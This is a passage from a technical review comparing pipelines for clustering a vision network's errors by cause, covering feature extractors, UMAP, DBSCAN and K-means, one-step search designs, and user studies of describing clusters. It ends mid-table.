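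A second tree, for coverage, had the same first branches but also split the pretrained features by reduction method. With UMAP, the median pipeline captured 85 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 55 per cent with PCA or no reduction. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the compact, well-separated groups that UMAP produces.

### When UMAP helps and when it hurts

The purity tree has no branch for UMAP among the pretrained features, but this doesn't mean that UMAP makes no difference. With ResNet-50 features, its effect on average purity depends on the clustering algorithm:

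| Algorithm | No reduction | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 76.0% | 94.9% |
| HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 61.4% |

UMAP raises purity by 19 percentage points with DBSCAN and lowers it by 32 with HDBSCAN. Averaged over the two algorithms, purity is 84.9 per cent without UMAP and 78.2 per cent with it. Anyone who judged UMAP by this average would discard it and miss the best pipeline in the comparison.

Trying one change at a time can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer starts with ResNet-50, no dimensionality reduction and HDBSCAN, which gives a purity of 93.8 per cent. Adding UMAP alone lowers purity to 61.4 per cent, and switching to DBSCAN alone lowers it to 76.0. The engineer would reject both changes, although making them together raises purity to 94.9 per cent. The engineer would lose only about one point here, but could lose more by starting from a weaker pipeline.

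UMAP evens out differences in density, which suits DBSCAN because it uses a single radius. It is less clear why UMAP should harm HDBSCAN. In the radio-receiver experiment, HDBSCAN split UMAP's output into more than a thousand pieces, but splitting tends to raise purity, and a purity of 61.4 per cent means that clusters contained several scenarios. HDBSCAN may have merged a few tight groups that lay close together because they scored as more stable in one large cluster than in separate ones.

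### The best pipelines

Seven pipelines had an average purity above 90 per cent. Four captured at least 90 per cent of the scenarios, and three of those four were also among the seven. None of these eight pipelines uses PCA, fine-tuning, an autoencoder or heatmaps.

| Features | Reduction | Algorithm | Average purity | Scenarios captured (of 29) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 |
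| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 |
| ResNet-50 | None | HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 |
| VGG-16 | None | K-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | K-means | 91.9% | 15 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | Below 90% | 25 or 26 | 97 |

(The team's figures for Xception's coverage imply 26 scenarios, but its table of costs lists 25.)

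Purity alone would be a poor basis for choosing a pipeline here. VGG-16 with K-means and no reduction comes within two points of the highest purity but misses 12 of the 29 scenarios. Inception-V3 with UMAP and DBSCAN has the lowest purity of the seven pipelines in the table but is the only one that captures all 29 scenarios.

The results strongly support combining UMAP with DBSCAN, which did well with all four pretrained networks. The evidence for preferring any particular pretrained network is much weaker, because all four versions captured every scenario on five of the six tested networks. They differed only on the back-seat network, where Inception-V3 captured all five scenarios, VGG-16 four, ResNet-50 three and Xception two.

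The back-seat network was also difficult for the other pipelines. The seven with the highest overall purity scored between 76.6 and 82.5 per cent on it, and almost always did better on the other networks. This may be because everyday objects look less alike than images with the same amount of blur, but the team doesn't report which of the five scenarios lowered the scores.

### Rare failures

Equal numbers of images per scenario make clustering easier than it would be in practice, so the team ran a second experiment with a random number of images for each scenario. They built ten sets of failures for every network, for a total of 60 sets and 290 scenarios. Half of these scenarios each made up less than 18 per cent of the images in their set, and the team called them infrequent. The table gives the share of scenarios that the eight selected pipelines captured.

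| Pipeline | Frequent | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 86% | 66% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, K-means | 86% | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 77% | 34% |

K-means handles small scenarios worst. The team chose K from the bend in the curve of squared errors, and leaving out a cluster for a small scenario hardly changes that curve. The scenario's images then end up in other clusters, which also makes those clusters less pure. DBSCAN can still find a small group if it is dense enough.

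Attaoui and colleagues recommend the pipeline of VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, mainly because of this experiment. VGG-16's lead over ResNet-50, 85 to 71 per cent, is reasonably convincing, but its lead over Inception-V3 is not, since a statistical test of the difference in coverage gave a p-value of 0.55.

The 18 per cent limit for calling a scenario infrequent is high, since a cause behind 17 per cent of all errors would be one of the first things an engineer noticed. The results for smaller shares are more useful. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN was the only pipeline to capture over 90 per cent of the scenarios that made up between 5 and 20 per cent of a set. No pipeline did well on scenarios below 5 per cent. Inception-V3 did best there, Xception captured a little over 40 per cent, and the K-means pipelines captured less than 35 per cent.

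Many real failure scenarios are probably in that lowest range. For example, the six head-pose errors at one end of the range of head angles made up 0.7 per cent of the 865 errors with a suspected cause. The experiment also set a minimum number of images per scenario, nine for the head-pose network, so it never tested whether a pipeline could find a group of three or four there. The abstract's claim that the results hold for scenarios present in a small percentage of the failing images is fair for 10 per cent but not for 2 per cent.

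### Failures that nobody injected

The ranking changed when the team clustered the networks' original errors. They could do this only for the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, where they could identify a suspected cause for some of the errors. They reran all 99 pipelines, and the table shows some of the results, averaged over the three networks.

| Pipeline | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
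| HUDD heatmaps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 92% | 91% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 87% | 95% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 86% | 97% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 84% | 94% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, K-means | 85% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 55% | 95% |

Heatmaps gave the purest clusters, but VGG-16 was the only extractor whose clusters captured every scenario. Attaoui and colleagues prefer VGG-16 because in a safety analysis missing a scenario is worse than having a less uniform cluster. That preference is sensible, but high coverage is easier to achieve here than it was for injected failures, because a cluster captures whichever scenario is most common in it, even if that scenario makes up only half of its images. Fine-tuned Inception-V3, for example, reached 95 per cent coverage with a purity of 55 per cent. Under the earlier requirement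 of 90 per cent, its coverage would almost certainly be much lower.

Heatmaps' five-point lead over VGG-16 in purity is also uncertain, because it is an average over only three networks. On the drowsiness network, almost any cluster is pure because nearly all the errors share a suspected cause, so the lead comes mostly from the other two networks.

Still, the reversal supports the suspicion that injected causes such as blur, which change the whole image, favour pretrained features over heatmaps. The gap between the two might have been narrower if the team had injected more causes that affect a small part of the image.

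The size of the disadvantage is unclear because the team's numbers conflict. According to the decision tree, no heatmap or autoencoder pipeline exceeded 70 per cent purity across the six networks. But a later table covering three of the networks gives HUDD heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN a purity of 99 per cent and a coverage of 96 per cent on injected failures. Both can be right only if the same pipeline averaged at most about 41 per cent purity on the other three networks. The later table also gives VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN a purity of 100 per cent, whereas the detailed results for the same three networks are 99.0, 93.0 and 99.6 per cent. Attaoui and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the later table is right, heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN can group blurred and dark images well, and the choice of features matters less than the tree implies.

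### The cost of inspecting the clusters

On the same failures, with 29 injected scenarios, the eight pipelines returned between 18 and 284 clusters. Attaoui and colleagues estimate the share of work saved as one minus the ratio of clusters to images. Judging by their figures, there were about 2,000 images, so VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, which returned 174 clusters, saves 91 per cent of the work. Even the pipeline with 284 clusters saves 86 per cent.

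This assumes that watching a cluster's animation takes no more time than looking at one image. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would see up to 870 images from the 174 clusters, which reduces the saving to about 56 per cent. With 284 clusters, the engineer would see up to 1,420 of the 2,000 images. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower because some clusters have fewer than five images. The VGG-16 clusters range from 2 to 76 images, and three quarters of them have 13 or fewer.

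The counts also leave out clusters that capture no injected scenario, although an engineer would have to inspect those too. The omission matters most for K-means. The team's search for K started at 5, so K-means must have returned at least 30 clusters over the six networks, but the table lists only 18 to 24.

The team suggests Xception as a compromise between coverage and the number of clusters to review, since it returned only 97 clusters and performed fairly well on rare failures. None of the eight pipelines would give a reliable count of faults. Inception-V3 captured all 29 scenarios but would give a count of 161. The closest count, 24, came from a K-means pipeline that missed nine scenarios. Dividing by a constant wouldn't correct the counts, because the excess varies between networks. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN produced 77 clusters for the head-pose network but only 8 for the back-seat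 network.

### Settings

The comparison tested one version of each method. The team tuned the reduction step on the head-pose errors, chose ten dimensions for PCA and two for UMAP, and used these settings for all six networks. A result such as "UMAP captures more scenarios than PCA" therefore applies only to those settings. PCA with 50 dimensions or UMAP with five might have done better. HDBSCAN's poor result after UMAP also applies only to the version tested, since the number of clusters it finds can change drastically with its minimum cluster size.

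Purity and coverage, as the team defines them, also don't account for how many images a pipeline leaves unassigned. DBSCAN could discard most of a scenario's images as noise and still get a perfect score if the rest formed one pure cluster. K-means has to assign every image to a cluster, even outliers, so these measures somewhat favour the density-based algorithms.

### Reuse and related comparisons

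Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on other networks, although researchers have adopted pipelines like those it tested. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50, UMAP and DBSCAN for handwritten digits and road images. The average of the Silhouette and DBCV scores was 0.69 for the digits and 0.47 for the roads. Since they tried no alternatives on these images, the scores don't show whether another pipeline would have done better. For text and Android apps, they ran new comparisons, starting with this pipeline and changing one step at a time. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count faults with VGG-16 and HDBSCAN, a pairing that isn't in any of the eight selected pipelines.

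Attaoui and colleagues expect their results to hold outside the car industry because ImageNet covers 1,000 classes of people, animals and objects. That reasoning is plausible for ordinary photographs but less so for X-rays, and it doesn't apply to text.

Studies of ordinary clustering, where the true groups are object classes or malware families instead of causes of failure, offer some indirect evidence. They agree most on the importance of features. *Deep Clustering of Remote Sensing Scenes through Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that the choice of feature extractor matters most for clustering performance. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) compared many extractors with six clustering algorithms on image collections and found similar trends across extractors regardless of the algorithm. This suggests that interactions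 as strong as the one between UMAP and HDBSCAN may be unusual, at least between features and algorithms.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) also provides some support for UMAP. Clusters of small photographs matched the true classes for 81.8 per cent of images after UMAP, compared with 75.1 per cent on the original features. The features came from DINOv2, a newer extractor than any of the four that Attaoui and colleagues tested, and UMAP reduced them to 20 dimensions instead of two.

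The evidence on clustering algorithms is mixed. HDBSCAN came last in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, largely because it often labelled half the samples as noise, which lowered its score. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) reports about 300 runs on three malware collections. K-means gave the best result on every collection, and DBSCAN was a close third on average, behind K-means and BIRCH. The main measure was homogeneity, which is similar to purity and also rises when there are more clusters than true groups. Someone with a new type of data therefore has better reason to follow the advice about pretrained features than to choose DBSCAN.

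Attaoui's *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* provides the code and notebooks for all 99 pipelines, so a replication could build on them. The most useful additions would be newer extractors such as DINOv2 or CLIP, several settings for each reduction method, and more injected causes that change only part of an image.

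## Varying one step at a time

Because every option an engineer adds multiplies the number of possible pipelines, many researchers compare methods one step at a time. They vary the method at one step while holding the other steps fixed, keep the best one, and move on to the next step. Statisticians call this one-factor-at-a-time experimentation, and machine-learning papers usually call it an ablation. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose pipelines for mispredicted Android apps and film reviews.

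### The procedure

For the apps, Zhang and colleagues had two candidate feature extractors, the malware detectors DeepDrebin and BasicDNN. For the reviews they had three, the language models RoBERTa, BERT and ELECTRA. Both kinds of data had the same three candidate reductions (PCA, UMAP and Gaussian random projection) and the same four algorithms (K-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN). The search had three steps:

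1. Fix UMAP and DBSCAN, and compare the feature extractors.
2. Keep the best extractor and DBSCAN, and compare the reductions.
3. Keep the best extractor and the best reduction, and compare the algorithms.

They started from UMAP and DBSCAN because that pair had performed best in Attaoui and colleagues' study of 99 pipelines. Each value in the table is the mean of the Silhouette and DBCV scores, averaged over two malware detectors or four review classifiers.

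| Step varied | Android malware | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Features | DeepDrebin 0.87, BasicDNN 0.67 | RoBERTa 0.92, ELECTRA 0.43, BERT 0.11 |
| Reduction | UMAP 0.87, PCA −0.21, random projection −0.21 | UMAP 0.92, random projection 0.14, PCA 0.13 |
| Algorithm | DBSCAN 0.87, HDBSCAN 0.44, agglomerative 0.29, K-means 0.27 | DBSCAN 0.92, HDBSCAN 0.89, agglomerative 0.38, K-means −0.06 |

UMAP and DBSCAN won on both kinds of data, with DeepDrebin for the apps and RoBERTa for the reviews.

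### What the shortcut saves

The malware column has nine scores, but three of them are for the winning pipeline, so the search covered seven of the 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible pipelines. For the reviews, it covered eight of 36. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ options at the three steps, the search takes $a+b+c-2$ runs instead of $abc$.

Varying one step at a time saves less computing time than one might expect from these numbers. Running a large network over every sample is usually the slowest part, and both designs do it once per extractor. The remaining steps are fast on small datasets. Judging by the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, each malware detector made about 165 errors and each review classifier made between 3,100 and 3,900. Running all 24 pipelines on those 165 apps would probably have taken minutes.

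Varying one step at a time saves more work when every method needs tuning over dozens of settings. It saves the most when a person has to judge the clusters, because looking through the output of 36 pipelines is tedious.

### What the search leaves open

The results show that no single change would improve either winning pipeline, at least by this score. This is partly luck, because if PCA had won the second step, the extractor would have been chosen using UMAP, which the final pipeline would not include.

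The search left out pipelines that differ from the winner in two or three steps, which make up 17 of the 24 for malware and 28 of the 36 for reviews. K-means did badly after UMAP, but it was not run after PCA. BERT's features did badly with DBSCAN, but they might have done better with HDBSCAN, which came within 0.03 of DBSCAN on RoBERTa's features. Zhang and colleagues call the winning pipelines optimal, but seven or eight runs can't establish that.

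They also left out the option of no reduction. Two of the seven purest pipelines in the 99-pipeline study clustered the original features directly.

Averaging over the tested models can hide further differences. DeepDrebin and BasicDNN serve as both extractors and tested models, so each seems to have extracted features for its own errors and for the other model's. A model's hidden layer might work best on that model's own errors, but the average can't show whether it did.

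The data used to select a pipeline also matters. Zhang and colleagues selected the pipelines on errors from the ordinary test sets, then used them to count faults on nine other sets of apps and reviews, including corrupted text and apps from later years. DeepDrebin makes about 9,100 errors on one set, which mixes ordinary apps with apps altered to fool the detector, and a pipeline that suits 165 ordinary errors may not work well on these.

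### When the best choice at one step depends on another

Two steps *interact* if the effect of a choice at one depends on the choice at the other. Attaoui and colleagues report the following purities for VGG-16 features on injected failures, averaged over the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks:

| Algorithm | No reduction | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 94% | 99% |
| DBSCAN | 78% | 100% |

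An engineer who compares the algorithms without a reduction will choose K-means by a margin of 16 points. After UMAP, DBSCAN is level or slightly ahead. UMAP raises purity by 22 points with DBSCAN and by 5 with K-means, and the difference between these effects measures the interaction:

$$I = (100-78) - (99-94) = 17.$$

If the steps did not interact, the best method at each step would be the same whatever methods the other steps used, and a search that varies one step at a time would find the best pipeline from any starting point.

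These figures come from the summary table that disagrees with the team's detailed results, but the detailed results show the same reversal. Over all six networks, K-means scores 93.2 per cent and DBSCAN 87.5 without dimensionality reduction, while after UMAP K-means scores 91.0 and DBSCAN 94.3. The interaction in the detailed results is 9 points instead of 17. Coverage also reverses, with K-means capturing an average of 78 per cent of each network's scenarios and DBSCAN 66 without reduction, compared with 82 and 97 per cent after UMAP.

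The next table uses the detailed results to show how many points of purity UMAP adds or removes, compared with no reduction, for each extractor and algorithm.

| Features | K-means | DBSCAN | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | −2.2 | +6.8 | +9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | +13.0 | +18.9 | −32.4 |
| Inception-V3 | −1.5 | +20.6 | −10.9 |
| Xception | −0.3 | +31.6 | −14.8 |

UMAP helps DBSCAN with all four extractors, so this benefit looks dependable, at least for images from cars and driving. UMAP works well with HDBSCAN on VGG-16 features but poorly on ResNet-50 features, so testing the pair with only one extractor could be misleading.

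### The same search from nine starting points

The one-step search can also be replayed from the detailed results. Four pretrained extractors, three reductions (counting "none") and three algorithms give 36 pipelines without fine-tuning. The search can start from any of nine pairs of reduction and algorithm, and one pass takes eight runs. The last column shows the results when the engineer repeats the three comparisons until nothing changes.

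| Starting pair | Pipeline after one pass | Purity | Purity after repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, K-means | VGG-16, none, K-means | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| None, DBSCAN | VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| None, HDBSCAN | ResNet-50, none, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| PCA, K-means | VGG-16, none, K-means | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| PCA, DBSCAN | Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| PCA, HDBSCAN | VGG-16, PCA, DBSCAN | 87.7% | 94.9% |
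| UMAP, K-means | ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| UMAP, DBSCAN | ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| UMAP, HDBSCAN | VGG-16, PCA, DBSCAN | 87.7% | 94.9% |

From the nine starting pairs, one pass leads to six different pipelines. Only two of the pairs lead to the purest pipeline, and one of them is UMAP with DBSCAN, the pair Zhang and colleagues started from. That makes it a sensible starting point for images, but not necessarily a good one for reviews or lists of app properties.

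A difference in purity of one or two points could easily come from the particular images or from UMAP's randomness, but 87.7 per cent is clearly worse than 94.9. The pipeline with 93.2 per cent purity misses far more scenarios than the one with 94.9, even though their purity is similar.

### The score that picks the winner

Attaoui and colleagues could compare pipelines by purity because they knew the causes of the injected failures. Zhang and colleagues relied on Silhouette and DBCV. Both scores increase with the separation between clusters, which UMAP tends to create, so averaging them doesn't remove UMAP's advantage.

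The size of the advantage depends partly on the space in which the team computed the scores, which the paper doesn't specify. Its pictures of clusters show the reduced features, so the scores may well use them too. If so, the comparison of UMAP with PCA uses scores from different spaces, and Wang and Ye proved that such a comparison can rank clusterings wrongly. The comparison of extractors has the same problem. Only the comparison of the four algorithms can have used scores from a single space, provided that all four received the same UMAP output.

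Even a gap as wide as 0.87 to −0.21 is hard to interpret without knowing the space in which it was measured. In the 99-pipeline study, DBSCAN on VGG-16 features reached a purity of 94.3 per cent with UMAP and 87.7 per cent with PCA. With ResNet-50 features, the figures were 94.9 and 69.8 per cent. The study used different data, but its results suggest that UMAP's real advantage can be anything from modest to large.

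The paper doesn't say how the scores treat noise points either. If the team used standard DBCV, which counts noise points as 0, DBSCAN's score of 0.93 on the reviews means that it clustered at least 93 per cent of the errors on average, and its 0.91 on the apps means at least 91 per cent. These minimums don't hold if the team removed the noise points before computing the score.

A high Silhouette score can also come from clusters that are too coarse to be useful, because two large groups with a wide gap between them can score very well while telling an engineer very little about why the classifier fails. In one of the team's later tests, 15 methods selected between 500 and 1,000 reviews for a classifier to label. The random selections contained an average of 109 mispredicted reviews, from only 2.8 clusters. A method that looks for inputs unlike the training data found 610 mispredicted reviews,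 from 2.7 clusters. Another method reached 16.7 clusters, so smaller clusters exist, but the pipeline that scored 0.92 probably puts most of the errors into two or three large groups.

The two scores sometimes rank the losing methods differently. On the apps, K-means scores higher than agglomerative clustering on Silhouette (0.51 to 0.33) but lower on DBCV (0.02 to 0.24), and their averages are almost equal. DBSCAN wins on both scores, so its first place doesn't depend on how one combines them.

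### Whether each method had a fair chance

Zhang and colleagues write that they used established methods to find optimally tuned settings, so that the comparison would be fair. This suggests that they tuned every method separately. They leave the details to an online repository and don't report in the paper how many settings they tried for each method, which score they used to choose between them, or whether they changed UMAP's settings with the clustering algorithm.

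The number of settings tried matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.09 above the average. A method tried with 20 settings would then appear to beat an equally good method tried with one by 0.09, which is three times the gap between DBSCAN and HDBSCAN on the reviews. UMAP followed by DBSCAN has at least four parameters to adjust, while PCA has one.

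Researchers in this area often choose settings by a score and then report the same score. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, whose way of counting faults Zhang and colleagues adopted, tried several settings of UMAP and HDBSCAN and kept those with the best Silhouette and DBCV scores. They then reported Silhouette scores of 0.64 to 0.75 and DBCV scores of 0.53 to 0.74. Afterwards they deleted the noise points, which made up 3 to 9 per cent of the test errors.

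They also looked at heatmaps of the features in each cluster and found that most clusters shared a pattern. This check isn't fully independent of the clustering, since any algorithm that groups similar vectors will produce clusters whose vectors look similar. Zhang and colleagues repeated the check with one cluster from the winning pipeline and one from another. For the apps, the other pipeline used BasicDNN, random projection and K-means, so it differed at all three steps and the comparison can't show which step made the difference. They also retrained models on single clusters, but only on clusters from the winning pipelines, so the retraining doesn't help compare those pipelines with the others.

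### Second passes and second starts

An engineer can improve the one-step search with few extra runs by repeating it. After the first pass, the engineer compares the extractors again using the newly chosen reduction and algorithm, then the reductions, then the algorithms, and stops when a full round changes none of the choices. In the replay on 36 pipelines, repeating the search raises the number of starting pairs that lead to the purest pipeline from two to six. Starting from DBSCAN without a reduction, for example, the repeated search takes 14 runs in total instead of eight.

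Repeated passes can't improve a pipeline such as VGG-16 with K-means and no dimensionality reduction, because changing any one step lowers purity. A second pass would also have added nothing to the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose search had already tried every one-step change to the winning pipelines.

In that case, the better check is to search again from a second starting point that differs from the first in both fixed steps, such as PCA and K-means. For the reviews, this adds at most eight runs, bringing the total to at most 16 out of 36. If both searches arrive at the same pipeline, the engineer has some reason to trust it. If they don't, the steps interact, and the engineer should at least compare the two results directly. In the replay, at least one starting point leads to the purest pipeline in 33 of the 36 possible pairs after repeated passes, compared with 15 of 36 after a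 single pass.

### Crossing the steps that interact

An engineer who already suspects that two of the three steps interact can reasonably test those two in every combination and vary the third separately. Dimensionality reduction and clustering are the obvious pair, because UMAP changes the distances and densities that the clustering algorithm uses. The engineer picks one feature extractor, runs every reduction method with every clustering algorithm, and then tries the other extractors with the best combination.

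This takes 12 of the 36 runs in the replay and finds the purest pipeline whichever extractor the engineer starts with, because UMAP with DBSCAN is the best combination for all four. Its lead with Xception is only half a point, so carrying the two best combinations forward would be safer, though it would take three more runs. On the data Zhang and colleagues studied, the basic version would take 13 of 24 runs for malware and 14 of 36 for reviews. The design will do less well if the extractor strongly affects which combination is best, as it does for UMAP with HDBSCAN.

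### Fractional factorial designs

A *fractional factorial design* runs a balanced selection of the combinations, so that each option appears equally often with each option at the other steps. The engineer then compares the options' average results. With only three steps, this comparison can be badly misleading. The table shows a balanced selection of four of the eight combinations of two extractors, two reductions and two algorithms, with purities from the 99-pipeline study.

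| Features | Reduction | Algorithm | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | DBSCAN | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | HDBSCAN | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50 | None | HDBSCAN | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% |

ResNet-50 averages 94.4 per cent here and VGG-16 80.8, a lead of almost 14 points, but over all eight combinations the lead is only 1.4 points. ResNet-50 happens to appear here with the two pairings of the other steps that work well, no reduction with HDBSCAN and UMAP with DBSCAN, so an interaction between those steps looks like an effect of the extractor.

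The averages are also better for no reduction than for UMAP, and for DBSCAN than for HDBSCAN. Choosing each step by its average therefore gives ResNet-50 with no reduction and DBSCAN, a pipeline that isn't among the four. Its purity is 76.0 per cent, lower than three of the pipelines in the table. A one-step search avoids this particular mistake because it only selects a pipeline it has run.

Fractional designs are more useful when there are more choices to make. Suppose an engineer comparing two extractors, two output dimensions and two values of `min_dist` also wants to compare two values of UMAP's `n_neighbors` and two minimum cluster sizes for HDBSCAN. These five choices give 32 combinations. A standard design with 16 runs can estimate the effect of each choice and the interaction of each pair if interactions among three or more choices are negligible.

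### Repeated runs and an independent score

None of these designs helps if the differences between pipelines are mostly chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the clustering scores vary between runs, so readers can't tell whether DBSCAN's lead of 0.03 over HDBSCAN on the reviews is more than chance. If scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.057. Averaging five runs of each pipeline would reduce that to 0.025.

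With only 165 errors, the choice of test apps probably matters more than the seed, so the engineer should also resample the errors and run every pipeline on the same subsamples. Some subsamples will be harder to cluster than others, but this affects every pipeline, so it largely cancels out when the engineer compares them.

The final choice should be based on a score that wasn't used for tuning. Attaoui and colleagues, for example, tuned some settings by Silhouette but compared the pipelines by purity and coverage. Tuning extra settings inflates Silhouette but can't inflate purity in the same way.

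This requires some errors with known causes, which Zhang and colleagues could have taken from their existing data. Their road-image test set includes images altered with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects. If the model got an image right before it was altered and wrong afterward, the corruption is the likely cause of the error. They also had a corrupted version of the film reviews. They could have run all 36 review pipelines on such errors and compared the purity and coverage of the clusters. That would have tested the choice of RoBERTa, UMAP and DBSCAN far better than comparing Silhouette scores could.

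## Inspecting and describing the clusters

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups without descriptions. Before an engineer can use a group in a safety analysis, someone has to describe it in a statement such as "the classifier fails when the driver wears sunglasses". Anyone can confirm that the frames in a cluster show sunglasses by looking at them. But the cluster contains only mispredicted frames, so inspecting it can't establish whether the classifier fails unusually often on drivers in sunglasses.

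### Which samples to look at

Studies of slice discovery usually show people the samples that the algorithm ranks highest. These tend to have a clear theme, but they can make a cluster look more uniform than it is, so a random selection is more representative. Samples near the edge of the cluster can then show how far the theme extends.

Looking at more images lowers the risk of missing a second theme. If that theme makes up a fifth of the cluster, the chance of missing it is 33 per cent with five random images, 11 per cent with ten and 4 per cent with 15. An animation makes it practical to look at the whole cluster. Fahmy and colleagues set theirs to 100 images per minute, so the 62 sunglasses frames would take 37 seconds.

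It makes sense to look at a few images from every cluster before studying any one closely, because several clusters may share a theme. The gaze network, for example, had two clusters of eyes with a barely visible pupil.

### SAFE's user study

Studies in this area usually assume that a person inspects five images per cluster. *HUDD* (2022), the paper on the HUDD software, bases the number on the team's experience and leaves a user study of the time saved to future work. Attaoui and colleagues tested the assumption with 19 doctoral students in Luxembourg and Ottawa. Most knew the basics of machine learning, and a few worked on safety.

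Each student answered three online questions, one with 5 images, one with 10 and one with 15. Each question used a different network (gaze, drowsiness or head pose), and its images were picked at random from a random SAFE cluster. The students ticked descriptions on a list, such as "The eyes are abnormally open", to say what the images had in common. They could tick several, or "None of the above". The team counted an answer as correct if it matched the likely cause, which they knew from the simulator settings.

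Of the 19 people's answers, 17 were correct with 5 images (89 per cent), 16 with 10 images (84 per cent) and 14 with 15 images (74 per cent), so the decline could easily be chance. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger sets are more tiring and more likely to include an image that doesn't fit, which can mislead someone looking for a property that all the images share.

The study suggests that five images are enough to recognise a cluster's main theme, but the checklist made the task easier than real inspection, where an engineer who meets an unforeseen condition has to describe it without help. The students were new to driver monitoring, though, and experienced engineers might do better.

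### Testing people's hypotheses

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe groups of images in their own words, then checked whether the model did worse on images that fit the descriptions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects to study: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors (photographs in which the network missed the object), which made 60 groups in total.

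The 15 participants were computer-science students with some experience of machine learning. For each object, they first saw 40 random photographs of it and the network's average accuracy. They then saw the top 20 images in a group, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one hypothesis about where the network fails, marked the images that fit it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Each participant did this for 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

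To test a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They called the hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on these matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the object. They tested only 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because they found fewer than 15 matches for each of the other 44.

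| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fit the hypothesis (of 20) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's is not. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong, since an accuracy measured on 15 images has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Even people who looked at unsorted errors were right about a third of the time, perhaps because they guessed that small or partly hidden objects are hard for most networks to recognise.

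Convincing groups often misled participants. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit a hypothesis, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as the 61 per cent for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues explain that these algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the failures from a condition that the network usually handles well. Suppose a network recognises 90 of 100 giraffes behind fences and does no better on other giraffes. A group of the ten it missed would still suggest that fences are the problem.

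People also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three participants gave the same hypothesis for only 25 per cent of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the groups, each participant gave a different hypothesis. One person's description is therefore weak evidence of what a group has in common, and even weaker evidence of why the network failed.

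Several participants wanted to see more than the top 20 images, and one asked to retrieve others while writing a hypothesis, to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve examples that support a hypothesis. They suggest showing counter-evidence as well.

### Searching for more failures with AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that lets users test a hypothesis while they are still forming it. It works in four steps:

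1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching images from a collection of five billion.
2. AdaVision runs the model on these images, and the user marks some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic.
3. AdaVision retrieves further images that resemble both the description and the failures found so far.
4. The user refines the description to fit the failures, or tries a new one suggested by a language model.

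In a study, 40 users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that only searched for the words they typed. Twelve users found at least two distinct problems with the full tool, compared with one using the simpler version.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet categories, including bananas and brooms. Each method supplied 30 descriptions, and the team measured how often two classifiers failed on 50 new images per description. Domino's descriptions came from two automatic methods, one that filled in templates with BERT and one that used a captioning model.

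| Source of the descriptions | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any photo of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
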